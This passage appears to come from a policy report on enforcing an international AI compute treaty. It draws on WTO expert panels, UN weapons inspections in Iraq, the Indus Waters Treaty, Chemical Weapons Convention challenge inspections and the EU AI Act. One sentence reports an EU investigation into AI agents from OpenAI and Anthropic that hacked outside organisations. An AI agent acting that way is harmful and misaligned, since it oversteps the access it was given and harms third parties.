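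UNMOVIC and its predecessor also enforced simpler limits. In 1994 the inspectors told Iraq that the missile's body must not be wider than 600 millimetres, which they could check with a tape measure, and banned the use of certain anti-aircraft missile engines in ground-to-ground missiles. Iraq never formally accepted these rules but obeyed them until the inspectors left in 1998. The Al Samoud 2, which Iraq developed in their absence, was 760 millimetres wide. For the same length, that width gives room for 2.3 times as much fuel as the earlier 500-millimetre version had.

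The number of parameters could play a similar role for AI, because anyone with the weights can count them. A model with 70 billion parameters would need to train on more than 700 trillion tokens to reach 3 × 10^26 FLOP, far more text than developers normally use. But a company could get around a parameter limit with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its own training text. A parameter limit could therefore help inspectors choose which models to examine, but they would still need to examine them.

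### The neutral expert on the Indus

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides the Indus and its tributaries between India and Pakistan, lets a single engineer decide technical disputes, whereas Blix's experts advised an official who had the power to act. The treaty lists 23 technical questions, mostly about the design of dams, that either government can take to this engineer, called a "neutral expert". The two governments choose the expert together, or the World Bank does if they can't agree. The expert's decision is final and binding for that project. Legal disputes go to a court of arbitration instead.

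Using an outside expert worked well for the Baglihar dam, which India was building in Kashmir. Pakistan thought the design would give India too much control over the river. The World Bank appointed a Swiss engineer, Raymond Lafitte, in May 2005, and he gave his decision in February 2007. India wanted to store 37.5 million cubic metres of water for the daily running of the power station, while Pakistan calculated that it should be allowed 6.2 million. Lafitte set the limit at 32.6 million. He also approved the gates that Pakistan had objected to and made India lower the top of the dam by 1.5 metres. Both governments accepted the decision and claimed to have won.

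In 2016 India and Pakistan disagreed about two other dams, Kishenganga and Ratle, and about who should settle the dispute. India asked for a neutral expert and Pakistan for a court. Pakistan argued that the same questions about the treaty's meaning would come up with every new Indian dam, while an expert's decision would settle only one project. India replied that these were technical questions on the treaty's list, which had to go to an expert first.

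The World Bank paused both requests in December 2016 because it feared contradictory decisions. After the two governments had failed to agree for more than five years, it appointed both an expert and a court in October 2022. India refused to take part in the court's proceedings. The court ruled in July 2023 that it had authority over the case, and the expert, Michel Lino, ruled in January 2025 that he had authority over questions about the design of the same dams.

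India suspended its participation in the treaty in April 2025, after an attack on tourists in Kashmir that it blamed on Pakistan. That August, the court issued an interpretation of the treaty's rules on dam design. India rejected the interpretation, and Lino continued his work without India.

The same confusion could easily arise over post-training, because A and B could disagree about whether counting it towards B's total is a legal or a technical question. The treaty should send every such case to the experts first and have them calculate the total under both readings. The council or a court would then choose the reading but could not change the numbers. If the total fell on the same side of the threshold under both readings, nobody would need to settle the legal point.

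The three cases compare as follows:

| | Second hormones dispute | Al Samoud 2 | Baglihar dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the experts | The WTO panel, after consulting both sides | Governments, at Blix's request | The World Bank |
| Time taken | 37 months for the panel's ruling | 2 days | 21 months |
| Who made the decision | The WTO panel | Blix | The expert |
| What happened to it | Appeal judges reversed it | Iraq began to comply within three weeks | Both governments accepted it |

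### Questions for an AI panel

For B's model, an expert panel could start with these questions:

- How many operations did the chips at the site perform between 1 March and 31 May?
- How many of those trained the model that B has submitted, with pre-training and post-training counted separately?
- What range has a 90% chance of containing each figure?

State A should be able to put these questions to a panel without the council's approval. India and Pakistan can each start the Indus Waters Treaty's neutral expert procedure alone, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention's group of experts is set up only if the Convention's Executive Council asks for one.

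Capability is harder to assess, for the same reason as in the Australian apples case. Experts can report what a model scored, but whether the testers tried hard enough is partly a judgement about how much risk the treaty allows. The treaty could replace that judgement with a rule. For example, it could treat elicitation as sufficient when a new team can't raise the score by more than 20 points on CAISI's scale in two more weeks. The experts could then check whether the testers had met the rule without deciding what counts as a reasonable effort.

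The WTO's rule against making one side's complaint for it suits an AI treaty less well than it suits trade disputes. In a trade dispute, the complaining government speaks for its own exporters and can choose what to object to. But if A complains about a run in March and the experts come across a larger one in June, every member of the treaty has an interest in knowing. The experts should report what they find while answering the question, but should not be allowed to search B's other projects for something worse. A and B should both have a chance to respond before anyone acts on the findings.

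### Choosing the experts

Most people who have trained a frontier model work or used to work for one of a few companies, most of them in the United States or China. In a dispute between those two countries, the WTO's ban on citizens of the parties serving as experts would exclude most of the best candidates. Panels would then routinely rely on the exception for expertise they can't find elsewhere.

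Some qualified people work in other countries. Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. Training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of a 3 × 10^26 FLOP limit, but the engineers who built it have run thousands of chips together for months and know what a genuine training log looks like.

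Experts' financial interests are a bigger problem than their nationality. A finding against B's company benefits its competitors and anyone who owns shares in them. Former employees of private companies often keep shares that they can't easily sell. A Canadian engineer who left an American laboratory three years ago may therefore have more to gain from a finding against a Chinese company than an American professor who owns no shares.

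The treaty should bar current staff and shareholders of any company that trains frontier models from serving on panels. It should admit former staff who have no remaining financial interest, because excluding them would leave mostly people who have never seen a training run of this size. Experts will also learn trade secrets from B's records, so the treaty body could pay them not to work for a competitor for a year or two afterwards. This would be expensive but well worth it to keep B's cooperation.

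The hormones ruling suggests that governments should also exclude from the panel anyone who took part in an earlier evaluation of the disputed model. Those people should instead explain that work to the panel as witnesses. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 together, so the British staff who took part could not sit on a panel about that model, even if Britain were not a party to the dispute. Someone who has only written that governments should halt AI development, or that compute limits are useless, has not judged B's model and could still serve if the panel included people with other opinions.

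Excellent scientists can also be wrong because they expect others to work as they do. UN inspectors visited Al Hakam, a factory that had made biological weapons, every year from 1991 to 1994 and found no proof that it had. UNMOVIC later explained that some of the best specialists had thought the building unsuitable for growing dangerous germs because its safety equipment was poor. They had applied the standards of rich countries, but Iraq had accepted the risk to its workers. An engineer used to the newest Nvidia chips might similarly decide that nobody could have trained a large model on B's older or slower hardware. The panel should include at least one person who has trained models on the type of chip in question.

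Finding suitable people after a dispute has begun would take too long, so the treaty needs a list of experts drawn up in advance. Lewik's *Panel of Experts* reproduces the article of the EU-Canada trade agreement that provides for a standing list of at least nine people. If the two sides can't agree on a panel, a fallback procedure can fill it from that list. An AI treaty would need perhaps 60 people, because it has to cover chips, power, training and testing. Member states should approve names by a large majority, because a consensus rule could let one government keep the list empty, as the United States has done with the WTO's Appellate Body.

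For each dispute, A and B would each name one expert from the list, and the treaty's secretariat would draw three more by lot from other countries. This combines the WTO's preference for outsiders with Blix's method, which included experts from governments that disagreed with one another. If A or B doesn't name an expert within two days, the secretariat would draw that state's expert by lot too.

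A purely random draw could produce an unbalanced panel. If half the candidates from other countries had worked for American companies, all three neutral experts would be former employees of such companies about one time in eight. The secretariat could prevent this by allowing at most one former employee of an American company and one of a Chinese company among the three.

Each expert should give a separate, sealed estimate, and the panel should report the median, because one dishonest expert can't move it far. Suppose the limit is 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the neutral experts estimate 2.6, 3.2 and 3.5 × 10^26, while A's expert says 4 and B's says 0.5. The average is 2.76, which is below the limit only because B's expert gave an absurdly low figure. The median is 3.2, and it would be the same if B's expert had said 2. An estimate of 3.2 is still too close to the limit to show whether the model exceeds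 it, unless the error is very small.

Separate estimates also reduce the damage from a conflict of interest that is discovered late. The second hormones panel had relied on Boisseau and Boobis throughout, and the appeal judges could not simply remove their contribution. With sealed estimates, the secretariat can discard the conflicted expert's estimate and recalculate the median. Both governments should have to raise any objection to an expert within two days of the appointment, unless the expert had concealed something.

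### Deadline, legal force and access

A site with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. In nine months, the longest that WTO rules allow a panel, it could perform more than 9 × 10^26, three times the limit of 3 × 10^26. In three weeks it would reach about a quarter of the limit.

Three weeks should be enough to settle a question about compute if companies have to keep their training records in a standard form. The treaty could allow three days to appoint the experts, 10 for B to open its records, four for the calculations and four for both governments to comment on a draft. The comments are worth the time because B might point out that the experts counted a group of chips that wasn't working. A dispute over capability would take longer, since someone has to test the model before the experts can assess the tests.

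The experts' numerical findings should bind the council. If the whole range lies above the threshold, the model is covered without a vote, and if it all lies below, A's complaint about that run ends. If the range includes the threshold, the council would decide whether the model is covered. It would also settle any dispute about the treaty's wording.

The drafters could protect a panel's findings from a veto by copying the WTO's rule for adopting rulings and letting a finding stand unless every council member agrees to reject it. In the draft AI agreement's council, both the United States and China would have to agree to reject a finding. Under the draft's present rule, either of them can block any decision.

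Both countries might find this arrangement hard to accept, but it gives the experts less power than the WTO's judges had. American governments objected mainly to how those judges interpreted the agreements, and a panel that only estimates quantities would have no authority to interpret the treaty. India accepted an engineer's figures for Baglihar but refuses to recognise the court that interprets the same treaty. A government could still leave the AI treaty if it objected strongly enough to an estimate.

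The experts need B's training logs, chip records and perhaps the weights. The WTO's exception for confidential information would cover nearly all of this, leaving A with a summary written by B or its company. A's nominee on the panel partly solves this problem, because that expert can read the full log in a secure room and tell A only whether the panel treated it properly. B's nominee should likewise be able to see A's evidence, and if A withholds an intercepted message from that expert, the panel should not rely on it.

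The treaty should set confidentiality terms in advance. In a WTO dispute over copyright, an American organisation supplied information on condition that its lawyers could review any document before it was made public. The arbitrators thought this might include their own decision, so they did not use the information. B's company could demand a similar condition for its training log and then complain that the experts had ignored its best evidence.

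Appendix 4 requires governments to answer an expert group's questions but gives the group no right to enter buildings. Blix's panel could work from papers in New York because inspectors had already visited the factories and copied the design files. A panel examining an undeclared model would have only the records B chose to send, unless inspectors had already visited the data centre.

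## Challenge inspections

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other member has no right to refuse. Article IX of the convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, creates this right, and Part X of its Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable. An AI treaty could copy both provisions almost word for word, but they would work badly at a data centre.

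### From the request to the report

A sends its request to the executive council and the director-general at the same time. The request gives B's name, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of the site, the rule B may have broken and the information behind the suspicion. It also names an observer A would like to send with the inspectors. The director-general confirms receipt within an hour, and the inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it.

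A can leave the site's coordinates out of the request and supply them just before the inspectors travel, as long as B receives them at least 12 hours before the team lands. The director-general picks the team from a list of specially designated inspectors, and no team member may be a citizen of A or B. B can turn the observer away, but the final report will mention the refusal.

Most of the deadlines run from the team's arrival at the point of entry:

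| Time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | B learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival | B starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | B accepts the perimeter that A drew or proposes another |
| 36 hours | B has brought the team to the perimeter, where it takes over watching the exits |
| 108 hours | B lets the team inside |
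| 192 hours | The inspection ends, if it began at the last permitted moment |

A's perimeter is a line on a map, at least ten metres outside any building. B may propose a different line, but it must enclose everything inside A's. If the two sides disagree after 72 hours at the site, B's line is used. These 72 hours and the 36 for getting there make up the 108. At chemical plants and weapons factories that B has declared, the team reaches the perimeter within 24 hours and enters after a briefing of at most three hours. B therefore has about four times as long to prepare an undeclared site.

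While they wait, the inspectors may take air, soil and wastewater samples in a strip 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They photograph and log the vehicles leaving and may look inside them, but they may not search people who leave or their personal cars.

Once inside, the team has 84 consecutive hours, unless B agrees to more. It sends the director-general a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to headquarters. B sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the secretariat to remove secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The final version is due within 30 days of the inspection and contains the facts found and an assessment of how far B cooperated.

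*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) gives an hour-by-hour account of an imaginary inspection that 28 experts from eight countries talked through in 2002. In the scenario, the United States requested the inspection on a Monday morning. Flights were nearly full, so four inspectors landed on Tuesday afternoon and the other 26 on Wednesday. The host government kept the first four at the airport until the rest had arrived, then drove everyone to the chemical plant, arriving at two on Thursday morning. The government let them in at five on Sunday morning, 108 hours after the first four had landed and almost six days after the request. It had sent the workers home, and nobody could find the keys to some of the buildings. The inspectors left with several unanswered questions, and the host's deputy foreign minister demanded damages.

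### Managed access

The inspectors negotiate with B over what they may see inside the perimeter, a process the convention calls managed access. B must allow as much access as it can within its constitution's rules on property and searches, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

Paragraph 48 of Part X lists some ways for B to protect sensitive information. B can remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off its computers and turn off their displays. It can restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain the chemicals on the convention's lists. It can also have the inspectors choose a fixed number of rooms at random or, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. B has to make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides plays no part in a violation. For example, it might lift a corner of a cover or let the team look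 into a room from the doorway.

British officials who ran trial inspections at their own government's sites concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. Tucker's experts pointed out that managed access has few if any benefits for the inspectors. In their exercise, the host let the inspectors pick five of a laboratory's 15 rooms by number. If the evidence was in one room, they had a one-in-three chance of choosing it. Several experts thought the inspectors should have walked past all 15 rooms with the doors open before choosing five.

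### Why nobody has requested one

Eight countries had held trial inspections by 2002, but no state has ever requested a real one. Bertha's *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2021) reports that members made no request in the convention's first quarter of a century. In the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), the director-general was still reporting to the council on his staff's readiness, and no request has become public in 2026.

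Members have accused one another of violations. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of keeping chemical weapons, and Cuba accused the United States of a violation at the US base at Guantánamo Bay.

On 7 April 2018 a Syrian government helicopter dropped a chlorine bomb on the town of Douma and killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, France and Britain fired more than 100 missiles at three sites, 76 of them at the Barzah research centre near Damascus. Greengarden argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the three states should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

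The states that suspected Syria may have feared that a challenge inspection at Barzah would find nothing. OPCW inspectors had already visited the site twice in 2017, under a special decision of the council, and had seen no sign of a violation. Syria knew about the first visit on 19 January, postponed it on security grounds and admitted the team on 25 February, which left more than five weeks to remove any evidence. The inspectors also didn't see every area. After another visit with the same result, Assad and Russia could have said that the OPCW had cleared Syria. Greengarden replies that a state can request another inspection, because the convention sets no limit on requests. That is true, but each inspection that found nothing would make the next request harder to defend.

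A request may also expose intelligence sources. Tucker thinks this risk may be why the United States never followed up its accusations against Iran. The convention requires the requesting state to provide "all appropriate information" behind its suspicion, and whatever the council receives is likely to leak. The experts at the workshop thought a state could describe its concern without naming its sources, and give the inspectors more detail privately. The need for secrecy does little to explain the lack of a request in Syria's case. Thousands of videos of the attacks were already public, and the allies revealed that they knew about the three sites by bombing them.

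The accused state could retaliate by requesting an inspection of its accuser. Greengarden suggests that several states make the original request together, so that Syria would have no single target, and expects the council to stop a baseless request. But three quarters of the council must vote to stop a request, so a Syrian request would be almost as hard to stop as an American one.

Governments also had less demanding alternatives. Five days after the attack, the OPCW sent to Douma the fact-finding team it had set up with Syria's consent, so no government had to make a formal accusation. Bertha notes that the secretariat cited only the director-general's general authority as its legal basis. This improvised arrangement produced reports, but the team investigated sites where chemical weapons had fallen, while a challenge inspection could have gone to sites where Syria made or stored them.

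Challenge inspections have become harder to use because no real one has ever taken place. Tucker's experts wanted one or two a year so that states would see them as routine, but five years after the convention took effect, they already thought it was too late for that. The first real inspection will attract a great deal of attention, and people will expect it to produce proof. A guilty state might well refuse to admit the team, as North Korea refused nuclear inspectors in 1993, and accept the embarrassment rather than let the team find filled munitions.

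No single explanation covers every case. For Syria, the most convincing explanations seem to be that the allies feared an inspection would find nothing and that other teams were available, because the allies had little left to keep secret and had already accepted the much greater risks of an air strike.

Syria did have hidden weapons. The OPCW (2026) has verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, but the old government had not declared everything. In January 2026, inspectors visited a Syrian military base that held undeclared items, according to another OPCW report (2026). In May they searched several more places with the new government's help and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets (AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)). Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013, and the team also found extensive documents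 (Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)). In July the OPCW's members restored Syria's vote (Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026)). By September the Syrians had destroyed at least 42 bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026)).

If those weapons were already in the same places in 2018, a challenge inspection with the right coordinates could have found them. The inspectors would have needed very good intelligence, and Assad would have had to let them in.

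### At a data centre

The inspected state may have 120 hours between receiving notice of a challenge inspection and the deadline for giving inspectors access. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, which the state could send elsewhere over a 10-gigabit-per-second line in about 27 minutes. By contrast, the bombs and rockets hidden by the Syrian government were still in the country 17 months after that government fell.

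Watching the gates is an old method that works for large weapons. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, June 2026) describes how 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. The method would work less well for AI models. Even if somebody cut the data centre's cables, an engineer could carry the model's weights out on a drive in a coat pocket, because the inspectors may not search people. Tucker's experts knew of a similar gap. During a trial at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at the change of shift, and the inspectors could check only the tankers and the large trucks carrying drums.

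Exit monitoring would be more useful for the chips. A hundred thousand H100s fill 12,500 eight-chip servers, which weigh about 130 kilograms each and more than 1,600 tonnes in total. B could not move them in five days without someone noticing. But the servers for a thousand H100s weigh only about 16 tonnes and fit into a few trucks. Those trucks could leave before B has to start recording vehicles, which is 12 hours after the team lands and may be a full day after B learns the location. The OPCW itself does not trust what B records before the inspectors reach the gate.

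Paragraph 48 causes a larger problem, because a data centre's computers are the evidence. At a chemical plant, the evidence is in the tanks and pipes, and the computers mostly contain business secrets. At a data centre, B could log off the computers, cover the racks and turn off the displays, explaining, often truthfully, that the machines hold customers' private data. The convention forbids B to use managed access to conceal a breach, but an inspector in front of a blank screen could not tell whether B was doing so.

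Inspectors who arrived after five days might still find a good deal:

| Evidence | Could B remove it in five days? | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, in minutes | The number of parameters, and what the model can do |
| Training logs | Yes, or B could alter them | Tokens, dates and chips used |
| Chips and the cables between them | Not at a large site | The most computing the site could have done, and whether it suited training |
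| Power records | Only with the electricity company's help | When the site ran, and at what load |
| Orders, invoices and overtime sheets | Only partly, since suppliers have copies | When the chips arrived and when people worked late |
| Staff | B could send them home or coach them | What the run was for |

The cables matter because training needs much faster connections between chips than serving users does, as Scher and colleagues point out. A company that only serves users has little reason to pay for such fast cables.

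An inspection without logs would narrow A's estimate of training compute but wouldn't settle a close case. Suppose the inspectors count exactly 100,000 H100s and the power records show 90 days at full load. If training used 16-bit numbers and achieved between 30% and 50% utilisation, the total is between 2.3 and 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. A's outside estimate was between 1.7 and 4.9 × 10^26. The new range is less than half as wide, but it still includes a limit of 3 × 10^26. The inspectors also couldn't tell how much of that compute went into one model.

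A treaty that limits chips as well as training would make inspectors' work far easier. The draft agreement allows no more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, so inspectors could establish a breach by counting chips, without having to find a model. This is probably the best reason to include a chip rule, even in a treaty with a much higher compute limit and a correspondingly larger allowance of chips.

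### Changing the rules

An AI treaty would have to reverse paragraph 48 for computers. From the moment B receives the coordinates, it should have to preserve every log and keep the machines switched on and logged in, because the contents of a chip's memory disappear when the power goes off. Inspectors could begin with a list of file names, sizes and dates, which reveals hardly anything about customers. The list would show whether the company had saved an 800-gigabyte file every few hours all spring. To look inside a file, inspectors could use a sealed computer of the kind researchers propose for testing.

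B could break these rules and delete everything, so the treaty should require copies of some records to be kept elsewhere. The electricity company could keep hourly readings for two years, and the internet provider could keep totals of the data leaving the site. These records wouldn't restore the deleted weights, but if they showed that two terabytes left the site on the night after the notice, inspectors could ask B to explain the transfer.

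At declared sites, the treaty could also limit the speed of the external connection. Text takes up little space, so a service that only answers questions in text can run on a slow connection. Sending two terabytes out would take 44 hours at 100 megabits a second and more than 18 days at 10. B would not install such a limit at a secret site. The limit also would not stop people from carrying drives out, so inspectors would need the right to search anyone leaving, at least for storage devices.

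The 72 hours of talks about the perimeter serve little purpose at a data centre, which usually has one fence. The drafters could apply the convention's timetable for declared plants and require access within 27 hours of the team's arrival. They could also station the inspectors in a nearby country before B receives notice, so that full flights wouldn't delay them. This would cost money, and the OPCW has decided against keeping its own aircraft because of the expense.

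The people at the site may be the most useful source of evidence left. The team should be able to choose which engineers it talks to, talk to them without officials from B in the room, and have B bring back anyone it has sent home. Tucker's experts expected to learn more from informal conversations than from formal interviews. Engineers who fear prison won't say much in either setting, but inspectors can ask several of them separately about dates and chip numbers and compare their answers.

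Challenge inspections of AI models require inspectors who can read a training log. At the time of the workshop, the OPCW recruited no experts in forensic computing, and it couldn't hire outsiders for a particular inspection. An AI inspectorate would need these experts on its permanent staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the OPCW and the nuclear agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also makes its staff leave after seven years, so it keeps losing experienced people.

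Competitive salaries for inspectors would be affordable. A hundred inspectors, about as many as the OPCW has, would cost $100 million a year at a million dollars each. At 2025 prices, $100 million would buy about 3,200 H100s, a small fraction of the chips in one frontier data centre. Governments may object to paying an inspector many times what their own ministers earn. Borrowing engineers from AI companies would be cheaper, but B would then have to let a competitor's employees into its server room.

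### The draft agreement's terms

Scher and colleagues reduced the convention's challenge inspection to six short clauses. B must admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, instead of 108 hours after they land. In the meantime, officials from a member state may watch the site and search vehicles and people as they leave. The searches would stop people from carrying things out in their pockets, provided the officials arrive in time. A's embassy might have someone an hour away, but a secret site in a desert could take much longer to reach.

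The clauses on inspections don't mention the network, so B could still send the weights away. If B has a seat on the council, it will also know about A's request before the 24 hours begin, so a three-day council debate would give B three more days. The convention avoids this delay by letting preparations continue while the council considers the case. The drafters could at least have the searches begin when A makes its request.

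Both A and B must approve the inspectors, and the agreement's technical body keeps lists of approved people. This should work in ordinary times, and it might reassure B enough to admit the team. But in a crisis, B could withdraw its approval from everyone on the list. A clause freezing the lists on the day of the request would prevent this.

The limit of 20 inspections a year per country is generous for large data centres. It may be far too low to enforce the draft's compute limit, because a thousand H100s can exceed that limit and fit in an ordinary building. If one tip in ten is correct, 20 inspections will uncover two sites a year. The council can change the inspection limit only by consensus.

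The draft also doesn't specify how long an inspection lasts, how the two sides agree on a perimeter, or what B may cover. It only requires inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information and to pass on what is relevant to the agreement. B could therefore argue that one hour is enough. Until the drafters write an annex, they would do better to adopt the convention's 84 hours than to leave the duration open.

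Other parts of the draft would help the inspectors. Members must protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, and the United States and China may interview AI researchers to check compliance with the ban on certain research. The researchers' own government may supervise those interviews, supposedly to prevent misconduct, but an engineer from a secret project is unlikely to confess in front of a supervisor from their own government.

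### Inspections that nobody has to request

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would avoid the need for an accuser. They studied a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties and concluded that states don't request challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful protector. Syria had such a protector in Russia. In an AI dispute, the suspected state may itself be one of the two strongest countries in the world, which would make other governments even more reluctant to request an inspection.

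The proposed organisation would continuously collect data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with readings that companies chose to share. An anomaly in the computing data would automatically trigger an inspection, without a request from any state. No government would therefore have to reveal a source, fear retaliation or face embarrassment if the inspection found nothing. The trigger would also have to bypass the council, where state B could otherwise block the inspection.

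The scheme leaves open how sensitive its triggers should be, which could determine whether it works. The power-meter detector that Kimpson and colleagues simulated has a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute reading. With 288 readings a day, each compliant site would produce almost three false alarms daily. Instead of reacting to every alarm, an organisation would have to wait for many suspicious readings in a row, or for two kinds of data to support the same conclusion.

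Suppose the world has 500 large data centres, five of them break the rules in a given year, and the trigger for a challenge inspection catches four of the five. If it also flags 5% of the compliant sites over the year, inspectors will make about 29 visits, and 25 of them will find nothing. If the designers cut false alarms to 1% of compliant sites, there will be about nine visits, and four will find a violation. But the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to require stronger evidence, which will make the trigger miss more violations.

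Even 25 visits a year that found no violation would be tolerable. Each would disrupt an innocent company for a few days and cause some worry about its secrets, but with 500 sites, each site would have one such visit about every 20 years. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids false alarms almost completely because its members have requested no challenge inspections in 29 years, but Syria kept its hidden weapons. Frequent visits would also make inspections ordinary, which Tucker's experts wanted and never got.

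The draft's yearly limit would become a problem, though, because a country with 400 of the 500 sites could expect about 20 false alarms a year, enough to use up its whole allowance. B might even cause false alarms on purpose, by running strange workloads at harmless sites until the inspectors had no visits left. Automatic inspections should therefore not count towards the limit on requests by states.

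The secretariat could also add some random inspections. If ten inspections in a year followed alarms and ten were random, and the secretariat didn't announce which were which, an inspection would no longer imply an accusation. B would also find it harder to work out which readings had led inspectors to it.

Triggers have a serious weakness against a state determined to cheat, because much of the data comes from B's own electricity companies and customs officers, and sharing readings is voluntary. The records might list a secret site as an aluminium smelter, with a constant load and no declared chips. A's satellite images might show that the building has the wrong kind of cooling for a smelter, and an engineer might tell A what is inside, but an automatic system would not have that information unless A shared it.

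A could pass such a tip to the secretariat privately, to be treated as one more reading. B would then not know whether a meter or a defector had prompted the inspection. But A could also invent tips to get a look at a competitor's data centre, so the secretariat should inspect on a private tip only if other data supports it. If A has only the engineer's word, it will have to make the accusation openly and request the inspection itself.

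## Burden of proof, refusal and the model's status during the dispute

Suppose A requests the inspection and the inspectors find 100,000 chips but no training log. The likely range for B's training compute still includes the limit, so each government can claim that the evidence supports its position. The result depends on which of them has to prove its case, what happens if B refuses access, and whether B's company may train and use the model in the meantime. Scher and colleagues let the executive council determine that a state broke their draft agreement, but they don't specify who must prove the violation or how strong the proof has to be.

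The accusing state usually has to prove its claim. At the WTO, the complaining government must present enough evidence to make its claim credible before the other side has to answer it. In a dispute over training compute, this rule favours the accused state, because it holds the training logs while the accuser has mostly satellite images and chip sales data.

### The EU's presumption

The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on the developer. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a page with the current legal text, general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities belong to the class for systemic risk. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure:

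1. The company notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. With the notice, it may argue that the model has specific characteristics that exceptionally make it free of systemic risk.
3. If the company doesn't substantiate this, the Commission rejects the argument and the model stays in the class.
4. If the company sends no notice, the Commission can designate the model itself. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts.
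5. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

A company can often send its notice before training begins. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, the law firm's copy of part of the Act's preamble, explains that developers plan large training runs and allocate compute well in advance. The firm's *Recital 113* says the panel's alerts should add to the Commission's own monitoring.

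The presumption is about risk and doesn't establish how much compute a company used. A company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP has to show that its model is harmless. But if a company sends no notice because it says it used only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, somebody first has to establish the true figure, and A and B are arguing about that kind of figure.

The European Commission has had the power to investigate AI models since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists its powers to demand documents, evaluate models, obtain access to them, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can also fine a company that refuses access or sends misleading information.

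Enforcement has only just begun. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. The unit that would evaluate the models has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Amendments this year postponed the rules for some high-risk AI systems but did not change the classification procedure.

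No company appears to have publicly contested a classification. The unresolved question is about models still in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers such cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent both companies requests after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

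The European Commission told Soares (2026) that a developer's duties for a model under the EU AI Act apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar whom Soares interviewed, calls the Act product legislation and sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before a model is released. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the law excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the EU market. If a treaty had the same exception, B could keep its undeclared model outside the treaty for years by claiming it was still being tested.

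The Act has leverage over companies because they want European customers. A Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That would hurt a Chinese or American developer with users in Europe, but not a government laboratory that sells nothing there. The Act also does not cover AI used only for defence or national security.

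A treaty would need something else that B wants, and chips are the best candidate. The draft AI agreement lets members sell AI chips to one another but not to outsiders. This restriction would matter less to a country that makes its own chips, as China increasingly does.

### What B should have to prove

A treaty could still include a similar presumption. State A would first have to show that a particular site had enough chips, power and time to exceed the limit. State B would then have to account for what the chips did over that period, and the council would presume that any unexplained chip time went into the disputed model. State B could meet this burden if the treaty required companies to keep records.

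B can't prove that it has no secret model anywhere, and a treaty shouldn't require it to. Before the 2003 war, the UN Security Council required Iraq to account for its old chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of them in 1991 and lacked the records to prove it. Hans Blix warned the council not to conclude from the gaps in Iraq's accounting that the weapons existed, but the US government treated those gaps as evidence of hidden stocks. American investigators searched the country after the invasion and found no stockpiles.

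### How strong the proof must be

In 2020, OPCW investigators applied the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" when they blamed Syrian forces for chemical attacks, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020). UN commissions of inquiry use the same standard. It is met, roughly, when reliable and consistent information would lead a prudent person to believe the claim, even if investigators haven't ruled out every other explanation.

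The International Criminal Court uses this test for arrest warrants. Its judges need "substantial grounds" to send a suspect to trial and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The International Court of Justice, which hears cases between states, demanded "fully conclusive" evidence when Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide.

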